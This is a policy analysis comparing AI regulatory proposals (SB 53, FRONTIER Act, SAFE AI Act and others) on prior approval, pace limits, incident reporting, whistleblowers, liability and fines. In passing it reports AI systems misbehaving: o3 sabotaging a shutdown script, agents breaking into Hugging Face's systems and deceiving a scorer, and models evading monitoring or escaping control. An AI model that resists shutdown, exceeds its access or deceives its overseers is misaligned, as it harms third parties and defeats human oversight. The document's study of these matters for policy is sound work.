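An invented case shows how much the choice of regime matters. On March 1, 2027, an evaluator finishes testing a model that one of the largest developers already uses internally and plans to release on March 22. With its safeguards off, the model took over a simulated hospital network in 6 of 20 attempts. A skilled tester needed four days to get past the safeguards. A real attack could cause more than $1 billion in damage, but it would take weeks to prepare, and nobody knows of anyone planning one.

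The danger is serious but hard to measure. If 6 of 20 independent attempts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 12% to 54%. The table assumes that each measure has passed and taken full effect.

| Regime | Who learns of the finding, and when | Who decides | What the developer may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The public, in summary, at release; the state, in the next three-monthly summary of internal-use risks | The developer | Use and release the model if it follows its own framework |
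| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | The Commerce Department and the developer, in the evaluator's next report, at most six months after the last | The developer, unless the Commerce secretary issues an emergency order | Use and release the model |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer; the 72-hour duty does not apply because the danger is not imminent | The developer | Use and release the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer; there has been no incident to report to Homeland Security | The developer | Use and release the model, with a working way to shut it down |
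| MONITOR Act | The regulator, before release | The regulator | Use the model internally, but not release it without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators, as they test | The Commerce secretary | Wait until the model meets federal standards |

Under four of the six regimes, the release goes ahead on March 22 unless the developer changes its mind. It might well do so, since it would want to avoid having to explain the score after an attack. If its safety framework promises stronger safeguards at this level of cyber ability, SB 53 would also require it to keep that promise. But if the framework sets a higher threshold, the developer could release the model on time and still comply with the law.

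Officials might not learn of the finding until long after the release. If the evaluator had sent its last report under the FRONTIER Act on February 28, the next could arrive as late as August 28, more than five months after customers got the model. The developer's own reports might warn the department sooner. Large developers must report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A bill could avoid this delay by setting a deadline of a few days for reporting serious findings, whether or not the danger is imminent.

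Now suppose the police discover on March 2 that a criminal group plans to use the model against hospitals as soon as it comes out. The danger is now imminent by almost any reading, even though the model hasn't changed. The department could go to court under Anthropic's draft, and the emergency powers in the other bills would become relevant. A threshold based on imminence therefore depends on knowing what criminals are planning. Evaluators can measure what a model does but rarely know this, and the people who do know often work for intelligence agencies.

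The SAFE AI Act handles this finding well only after its long start-up period. If Congress passed it on January 4, 2027, most of its rules would take effect in July 2028. On March 1, 2027, the secretary would have only the emergency power, which would probably not cover a danger that was serious but not immediate.

A regulator should have options besides approving or blocking a release after such a finding. It could let approved security teams use the model first, give the developer 30 days to strengthen the safeguards, and order a retest by someone who had not seen the changes. Hospitals would gain time to fix their own systems, and a developer that strengthened its safeguards well would still release its model in the spring.

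### Limits on the pace of development

A release rule can't do much about models that a company uses only to build other models. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The revised FRONTIER Act is more modest. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, it adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, which was missing from the July text.

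California's SB 27, which State Sen. Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026, would impose stricter limits. Developers could use only a certain proportion of their computing power for AI research and would have to wait before using a new model for that research. The state could also limit how fast or how far AI abilities grow. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed the bill but admitted that a year earlier he would have worried too much about poor or overly aggressive implementation. He expects good objections to its main provisions.

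One objection to a proportional limit is that a company can raise it by buying more chips. If the limit is 10%, a developer with 100,000 chips may use 10,000 for AI research. After doubling its fleet to serve more customers, it may use 20,000. Better algorithms would also let the same chips do more research. A fixed limit on computation avoids the first problem but not the second, so regulators would need to keep lowering it. They would also have to decide what counts as AI research when the same agent writes ordinary software and speeds up the training code.

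Limits on ability are closer to what legislators care about, but they need a stable measure. If a harder benchmark replaces one that models have solved, scores can fall even though the models have improved. A developer could also let its models improve slowly on the official test and quickly at everything else. CAISI could reduce this problem by using several tests and keeping some secret, though it would still have to judge whether a jump in scores came from one lucky training run or from a lasting change.

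Some legislators want to measure the problem first. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act that would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems research and develop their successors. The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July. Over 1,300 people who work for the main AI developers signed it, some of them chief executives or chief scientists. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies take the danger seriously, but the signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown now.

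#### A ban

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar went furthest in September 2026 with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. It would prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence or could overthrow governments, and systems with certain dangerous traits, such as subverting shutdown commands. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place.

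The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the ban would cover existing systems. The trait of resisting shutdown shows why that is plausible. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite being explicitly told to let itself be shut down. Read literally, the trait might cover o3, which was far from superintelligent. Drafters could require the behavior to be frequent and to occur outside artificial tests, but then a dangerous system would have to operate for a while before it could be banned. In November Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

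### The case against prior approval

#### Delay

Licensing delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. Suppose a 45-day review costs a developer $10 million a day in lost profit, or $450 million. Suppose also that 1% of such models have a flaw that would cause $100 billion in damage, and that reviewers catch the flaw half the time. The review then avoids an average of $500 million in damage per model, slightly more than it costs, before counting what users lose by waiting. If only 0.1% of models have the flaw, the review avoids an average of $50 million, far less than it costs.

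Nobody knows which of those percentages is closer to the truth, and the answer will differ between models. Regulators could therefore give every covered model a quick screening and reserve the long review for those with alarming results. A deadline would also help, but Congress would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval is reasonable for a model that passed the screening but reckless for one that failed.

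Officials also have an incentive to be too cautious. The public will blame a regulator who approves a model that causes a disaster, but few people will notice a discovery delayed six months by a refusal. Developers have the opposite incentive, since they earn money from an early release and would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. A good law can make both the regulator and the developer publish their reasons, so that outsiders can see whether a decision leaned toward caution or release, though it can't remove either bias.

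#### Protecting the largest companies

Marcus warned the 2023 hearing about rules so burdensome that only big companies could follow them. In a 2024 bill on extreme AI risks, senators proposed that the U.S. Congress declare that new requirements should "not bar new entrants". The concern is reasonable, because much of the cost of an application doesn't depend on the applicant's size. A $20 million application would take 4% of annual revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.1% at one that earns $20 billion.

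Most bills exempt companies below a revenue or spending threshold, which protects small firms but not a well-funded challenger that has just crossed it. The government could reduce that challenger's burden by running the tests itself and charging fees in proportion to revenue. Even then, an established developer would know the examiners and have past applications to reuse. Congress could require regulators to publish past decisions, with dangerous details removed, so that newcomers could learn from them.

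#### Regulators without the skill

Blumenthal told the 2023 hearing that companies would easily outmaneuver a new agency unless Congress gave it scientific expertise as well as money. CAISI still has a small staff, and evaluators lack agreed methods for some of the most serious dangers. Khan's commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) adds that OpenAI's blueprint does not define "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation and liability depend on the term. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop the missing methods later, together with the firms it evaluates.

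The hardest objection to answer is that a regulator who can't measure a danger but must approve or refuse every model will end up trusting the developer's account or relying on instinct. This objection is weaker against a license that covers only hacking ability, which evaluators can test fairly well, than against one that also requires proof that a model will never escape control. Congress could begin by requiring approval for cyber and biological dangers, keep a power to block models over other dangers, and extend the license as tests improve. Under the current informal system, officials make the same judgments with the same limited methods, and outsiders can't check them.

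#### An advantage to China

Cruz's question to Altman assumed that requiring prior approval would make America lose the AI race. This argument is weaker than it sounds if the rule covers only release, because a developer waiting for approval can keep training its next model and using its best one for research. The delay therefore sets back its customers before it sets back its own research. It may also slow foreign rivals that depend on distilling American models. The developer does lose revenue, though, and might have less to spend on chips.

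The argument is much stronger against bans and limits on pace, which restrict the research itself. An American company that kept to a limit for two years could lose its lead to a Chinese company with no such limit. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for an international effort, which would address this problem if China took part and other countries could verify that it kept its promises.

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi (D-Ill.) offered a simpler principle at a House hearing on China. He said no company, American or Chinese, should release an AI system before people know it is safe. Congress can apply this principle to Chinese products sold in the United States, but it can't prevent a Chinese developer from using a dangerous model at home or publishing its weights. A license would still protect Americans from dangers that only the most capable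 American models create, as long as those models stay ahead.

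## Incident reports, whistleblowers and penalties

Officials can't block or shut down a model for a problem they don't know about, and testing before release finds only some problems. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, wants lawmakers to add adverse-event reporting so that the government can respond when a model goes wrong in use. The bill has no standing system for this. It defines an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, scheming and threats to critical infrastructure, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. But the definition guides the Energy Department's tests, and the bill doesn't require developers to report such incidents when they happen.

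### What counts as an incident

The FRONTIER Act's July text does create a duty to report. It applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gets into a frontier model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of the model.
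4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

California's SB 53 has almost the same list, but it counts theft of weights and loss of control only if they cause death or bodily injury. If a thief copied a company's best model, the company would not have to report a critical safety incident until somebody got hurt. The federal text drops that condition, which makes it much more useful as an early warning, but it does not define loss of control. An agent that ignores a stop command for two minutes might count at one company and not at another, so the bill needs a definition that covers how long the failure lasted and whether it reached anyone else's systems.

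| Measure | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 72 hours after the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
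| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office |

In California and under the FRONTIER Act, developers must report an incident to the police or a similar agency within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The FRONTIER Act makes this an exception to its 72-hour rule, so a lawyer could argue that developers need not tell the Commerce Department about the most urgent incidents at all. Local police are unlikely to know what to do about a model that has escaped its developer's control.

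#### The deadlines in the Hugging Face case

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about the Hugging Face attack on July 19, and the company disclosed the attack publicly two days later. If the reporting deadlines are counted from the alarm, OpenAI would have met both the federal deadline of July 22 and California's of August 3.

The reporting period could have started earlier, on July 5, when OpenAI staff dealt with a related security incident without understanding its significance. If the facts they had were enough to support a reasonable belief that the company had lost control of its agents, the federal deadline would have passed on July 8, eight days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. California's deadline runs from discovery, so a company that misunderstood the evidence could say it had not yet discovered the incident. The federal wording is better because it gives developers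 a reason to investigate odd events quickly.

California's incident-reporting law might not have covered the attack in any case, even though it was the year's best-known AI incident and OpenAI has its headquarters in the state. Nobody was injured, so the attack would not qualify as a loss of control. The agents did use deception, but OpenAI could argue that they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, not the company's monitoring.

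### Counting incidents that nobody reports

At the September 2026 hearing on rogue agents, Sen. Andy Kim worried that policymakers don't know how many such incidents occur, because many may never become public (Liu). Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained in their coalition letter that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models".

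A reporting duty would help reveal incidents that developers know about but don't disclose. The Commerce Department could compare reports from different companies and notice when two had the same failure. From 2028, the department would give Congress anonymized totals every year. Members of the public could also file reports, so Hugging Face could have told the department about the intrusion without waiting for OpenAI. The department would have to review every report from a developer, but it wouldn't have to review reports from the public.

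The reporting duty would not reveal incidents that nobody notices. UK AISI took three days to spot its agents' attacks on real targets, and Anthropic's search of 141,000 transcripts missed one of four break-ins. A developer that monitors its agents less will have less to report, unless the law sets a minimum standard for monitoring.

Regulators could estimate what is missing with a method that biologists use to count fish. The developer and an outside reviewer search the same logs separately and compare their lists:

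estimated total ≈ (developer's finds × reviewer's finds) ÷ finds on both lists

If the developer finds 30 incidents, the reviewer finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50. Together they have found 38, so about 12 are still undetected. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every incident is equally easy to find. But both searches tend to miss well-hidden incidents, so the true total is probably higher. Even a low estimate would be a better answer to Kim's question than a count of reports, particularly if developers also had to disclose how many agents they had run.

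Aviation offers a way to get more reports of near misses. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot files within ten days. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year. The FRONTIER Act offers developers confidentiality but no leniency. Congress could add leniency for minor incidents and near misses while keeping the fines for a company that hides the theft of its model weights.

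### Employees who speak up

A developer's employees are the people most likely to know if it breaks its reporting duty. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) records a hearing for insiders that Sen. Blumenthal chaired on September 17, 2024. The witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google research scientist; and David Evan Harris, who advised a California group on technology and democracy.

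Saunders testified that there were long periods when weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him and hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Testing the models would not have revealed this, and no law at the time required OpenAI to report it.

Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all asked for whistleblower protection. *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024), from Whistleblower Network News, reproduces their exchange with Blumenthal. Saunders wanted a government contact who understood the subject and had some power to act. Mitchell said an employee thinking of speaking up is alone "against a company making a ton of money", and suggested an agency that such people could call for advice. Toner said existing law was little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and many worrying practices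 in AI were legal. Blumenthal agreed that leaving safety features out of a product might be unethical without being illegal.

The problem Toner described would shrink if Congress regulated the companies. If late reporting were illegal, an employee who revealed it would be reporting a violation. But some dangers will always fall outside the rules, so Saunders also asked for protection for employees who suspect a risk to society even when no law has been broken.

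#### Protections since the hearing

SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees from retaliation only if their work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger is not covered. Protected employees can report a violation of the act itself or a danger from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel.

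The main federal proposal, which Sen. Chuck Grassley (R-Iowa) introduced in May 2025, is broader. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists five co-sponsors from both parties, including Hawley. The bill would protect workers who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or public health or safety. A worker who suffered retaliation could be reinstated with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), which listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Sen. Chris Coons (D-Del.) offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill and extended them to contractors.

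The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft, had a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Its sponsors left that section out when they introduced the frontier rules separately in July as the FRONTIER Act. The July bill would fine a company for hiding an incident but would not protect the employee who exposed it.

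Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, find three gaps even in Grassley's version:

- It would make a nondisclosure agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but it would not punish the company for writing one. Employees who don't know that an agreement is unenforceable stay quiet anyway. In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission treats imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself, and one case ended in an $18 million penalty.
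- It covers only people the company pays. An unpaid academic who finds a dangerous flaw could lose access to the model.
- It doesn't clearly stop a company from taking back an employee's shares. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize OpenAI, which backed down after press coverage.

The equity gap looks the most serious. If a researcher earning $300,000 a year spent two years out of work before winning the case, double back pay would come to $1.2 million, well short of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

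Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people in this position, so he isn't a neutral observer. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would also protect employees who go public because official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. This is riskier because a public warning about an unfixed flaw could help attackers. Congress could limit the protection to disclosures of what people need to know to protect themselves.

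Retaliation is hard to prove under any of these bills. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after the executive objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which the executive denies, and an outsider can't tell who is right. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes such cases somewhat easier to prove because the test is whether the employee's report contributed to the firing. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the employee need not prove a retaliatory motive.

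#### A resignation that moved the Senate

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, reports that he left partly because the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. His resignation was the main reason for safety talks among Sens. Amy Klobuchar (D-Minn.), Ted Cruz and John Thune (R-S.D.), the majority leader, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Rep. Ted Lieu responded to the resignation by renewing his call for a kill switch. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

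Saunders's testimony described a particular weakness that an inspector could check, which is more useful to someone writing a law than Coxon's account of what his colleagues believed. Yet it took eight months for a bill to follow the 2024 hearing, and the bill then sat in committee, while Coxon's resignation led party leaders to start negotiating within days. Alarm over the summer's attacks probably explains much of the difference.

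### Who pays for the damage

Officials can learn what happened from reports and whistleblowers, but neither compensates anyone. At the September hearing, Hawley proposed the rule "if you break it, you pay for it", which he called a standard doctrine of American law.

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told Liu that victims might already be able to sue for negligence, defective products or unfair business practices, but predicted "a lot of confusing case law". He urged senators to consider strict liability when an AI agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a victim has to prove that the defendant caused the harm, but not that the defendant was careless. American courts already apply this rule to blasting with explosives.

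Under the *Carroll Towing* formula, a developer isn't negligent if it skips a $40 million safeguard that would avoid only $30 million in expected damage. If an attack then causes $1.5 billion in damage, the victims recover nothing under negligence law but the full amount under strict liability. The safeguard still wouldn't be worth buying under strict liability, but a developer that must pay for every accident has more reason to consider whether to launch thousands of agents with reduced safeguards at all. Victims also wouldn't have to prove which precautions were reasonable, which is difficult when the developer has the logs.

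#### Intent without a person

Criminal law is a poor fit for autonomous agents because it usually requires a guilty state of mind. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. No one at OpenAI is known to have intended to break into Hugging Face. The agents carried out the break-in, but the law doesn't treat software as a person who can commit a crime. A company can be guilty because of what its employees intended, but this rule doesn't extend to agents because they aren't employees.

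A civil case may test part of this problem. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, which also requires a defendant to have acted knowingly. The group is not seeking damages but wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

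Congress could avoid the question of intent by making developers responsible for what their agents do. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a regime Hashim and colleagues call ambitious. The bill's sponsors, quoted by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, also promise civil penalties and want the law to be "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Rep. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

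The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Sen. Dick Durbin (D-Ill.) in September 2025, relies on product liability instead. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes it as a minimum on which states could build. Under the text on Congress.wiki, someone who blames a defective design must normally prove that the developer could have reduced the risk with a reasonable alternative. A parent could do that for a chatbot that lacked an age check. It would be much harder for the victim of a rogue agent, who would have to show that different training would have prevented the attack, because only the developer could run that experiment.

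#### What developers say against it

Developers have objected most strongly to being held responsible for other people's conduct. When California debated SB 1047 in 2024, Meta argued that the bill would make developers of open models liable for uses they couldn't control. The argument is fair when a stranger has modified a published model, but it doesn't apply to a company whose own agents attacked someone during a test it ran. In the same debate, Anthropic preferred to hold companies responsible for catastrophes that had happened rather than let regulators punish them before any harm occurred.

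Some in Congress would instead limit liability. Under the RISE Act, also on Congress.wiki, a developer that met certain conditions would be immune from civil claims over its product's errors. The bill is aimed at tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers, and relies on the developer's technical disclosures. Immunity may be reasonable when a doctor checks a model's answer before acting on it, but AI agents often act without anyone checking.

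Liability is also limited by what a company can pay, which legislation cannot change. A company worth $200 billion that causes $1 trillion in damage can pay at most a fifth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized harms, but for the largest ones a legislature needs powers that take effect before the damage is done.

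Lawsuits may also make companies less candid, because an honest incident report is useful evidence for a plaintiff. Congress addressed this problem in a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies, which bars courts from admitting the reports companies file under it. Plaintiffs can still prove the same facts in other ways. The FRONTIER Act's July text has no such rule for incident reports, and it would be worth adding one.

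### Fines measured against revenue

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would fine violators at least $1 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the minimum fine would cost it 0.7% of its revenue. That is too little to support Biometric Update's judgment that the figure is "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies". A company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose 73%. Since the bill has no revenue threshold, its fine would be ruinous for a small developer but minor for a very large one, unless a court went far above the minimum.

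The table shows what a single violation lasting 30 days could cost the $50 billion company.

| Measure | Fine | Cost of a 30-day violation | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million | 0.002% |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million a day | At least $30 million | 0.06% or more |
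| FRONTIER Act, reporting duties | Up to $1 million a day | $30 million | 0.06% |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Up to $10 million a day | $300 million | 0.6% |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion | 3% |

California's maximum fine equals about ten and a half minutes of the company's revenue. The June draft of the Great American AI Act was the first of the two House texts to set daily fines. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* called this a vast expansion of the state caps. That is accurate, but a company paying $1 million a day would still take more than four years to reach the European maximum. The smallest federal fine, for operating without registration under the FRONTIER Act, is $10,000 a day, or about six seconds of revenue.

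A fine deters a company only if the company expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose that deploying a model unlawfully earns an extra $10 million a day. If the company were sure to pay a fine of $1 million a day, it would still keep $9 million. If regulators catch only one violation in four, the fine must exceed $40 million a day to make obeying the law more profitable. Better detection therefore deters violations as a larger fine would, which is another reason to protect whistleblowers.

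A fine set as a percentage of revenue adjusts to the size of the company, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. European privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue, and the largest so far, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1% of its 2022 revenue. Such a fine would also be small for a laboratory with few sales, so Congress could base it on revenue or AI spending, whichever is larger.

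Some penalties don't depend on the company's size. The Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance with the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules, and anyone who willfully broke an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years. An executive would have to serve that sentence personally, whereas shareholders can bear the cost of a fine. But the July text allows prison only for violations of emergency orders, so an executive who deliberately hid an incident would expose the company to a daily fine but face no criminal penalty under the bill.

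## Getting a proposal through a legislature

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the duties, powers or penalties described above. A selective tracker of federal AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed one as enacted by mid-June, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The laws that cover frontier models come from a few states and the European Union, and most of them passed only after losing a large part of what was first proposed.

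### California's first attempt

State Sen. Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that reached the governor would have required developers of the largest models to:

- write and follow a safety protocol, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable harm
- keep the ability to shut a model down completely
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
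- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents within 72 hours
- protect employees who raised concerns.

The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check who their customers were and be able to cut them off. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have thought the bill too burdensome at the time.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode AI) sponsored the bill and argued for it in Sacramento. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it publicly. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet opposed it, as did Google, Meta and OpenAI, which argued that rules on frontier models should come from the federal government. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked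 Gov. Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Two years later, one of them, Rep. Ro Khanna, was calling for new models to be certified.

Wiener made concessions in August 2024, dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic, which had asked for changes of this kind, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both chambers passed it by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

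Besides warning about a false sense of security, Newsom objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. The first objection suggests a law that covers more models, while the second suggests one that covers fewer uses. The second also fits ordinary products better than the dangers the bill addressed, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid has that ability even if most customers use it to write emails.

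### What SB 53 kept

Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI. One of the group's leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. Wiener rewrote SB 53, a bill narrower than SB 1047, to match these recommendations.

SB 53 kept the safety protocol (now called a framework), incident reports and whistleblower protection. Wiener left out the shutdown requirement, the duty to hold back dangerous models and all the rules for computing providers. Legislators added mandatory outside audits in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote, so developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. A draft clause would also have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers turned out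 to pose catastrophic risks, but CSIS notes that legislators dropped it too. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

In November 2026 Ziosi and 12 co-authors examined California's SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They describe the law as a way out of an "evidence dilemma," in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives officials a role in checking it. They call it "a critical first step" but say California still needs more people and organizations able to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a way to address AI that automates its own research.

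The law had been in force for only ten months, so the report is mainly a guide to decisions officials still have to make, such as how much detail to demand in a framework and which incident reports to look at first. Its authors know the law unusually well, but some have a stake in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic. Another author now works for the state office that receives incident reports. Their finding about incidents is convincing anyway, because SB 53's definition might not have covered even the Hugging Face attack.

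### New York's amendments

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The bill as passed prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Gov. Kathy Hochul signed it that December after obtaining amendments that removed the prohibition, cut the fines by 90%, and brought the definitions close to California's. The amendments did not restore the outside audits and whistleblower protection that earlier drafts had included.

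CSIS calls the loss of whistleblower protection in New York's bill a missed opportunity. A concession on cost does not easily explain the loss, since the protection costs companies little and California's law already required it. New York did keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

### How Europe came to require evaluations

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and medical devices. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the two bodies that had to approve the law, the European Parliament and the Council of national governments, were still working on their positions. In June 2023, Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models.

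During negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy resisted stricter rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023 they proposed codes of conduct, initially without penalties, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The proposal nearly ended the negotiations. The final talks lasted three days in December and produced two tiers of obligations. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, and developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

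According to CSIS, nobody in the 2023 European negotiations seriously considered a compulsory shutdown power or duties for computing providers, not even the members of Parliament who wanted the strictest law. California's legislature therefore passed tougher terms in 2024 than European negotiators had been willing to discuss.

The negotiators left the details to a code of practice, which experts finished in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign it, and Meta refused, but those that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the law. The code requires outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. Industry groups said this requirement went further than the law. Bengio, who helped lead the drafting, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". As long as qualified evaluators are scarce,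 the second exception could excuse many developers.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The law exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so it is unclear how far these powers apply to the internal work that led to the Hugging Face attack.

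### Congress and the state laws

Most federal proposals have offered companies relief from state laws in return for new federal duties. The first attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that House Republicans put into a 2025 budget bill, offered only the relief. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. Sen. Marsha Blackburn (R-Tenn.) led the effort to remove it but did not oppose preempting state laws in principle. In March 2026 she published a draft that promised "one federal rulebook for AI", while House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS bill to protect the states' power to legislate (Biometric Update reported both).

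| Proposal | Effect on state law | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocks most state AI regulation for ten years, later cut to five in a failed compromise | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Blocks laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Blocks new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date | Pending in House committees |
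| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws | Never published |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Overrides state powers over catastrophic risk | Anthropic promised to revise this part |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act, November and December 2026 | Leave stronger state laws in place | Summary, discussion draft and announcement |

#### The June draft

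The Great American AI Act would have blocked only laws that regulate a model's development, not its use. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the two to be hard to separate. A state could probably still regulate how companies offer chatbots to the public. But if its law required a change in how a developer trains or tests the model before release, a court might decide that the law regulated development.

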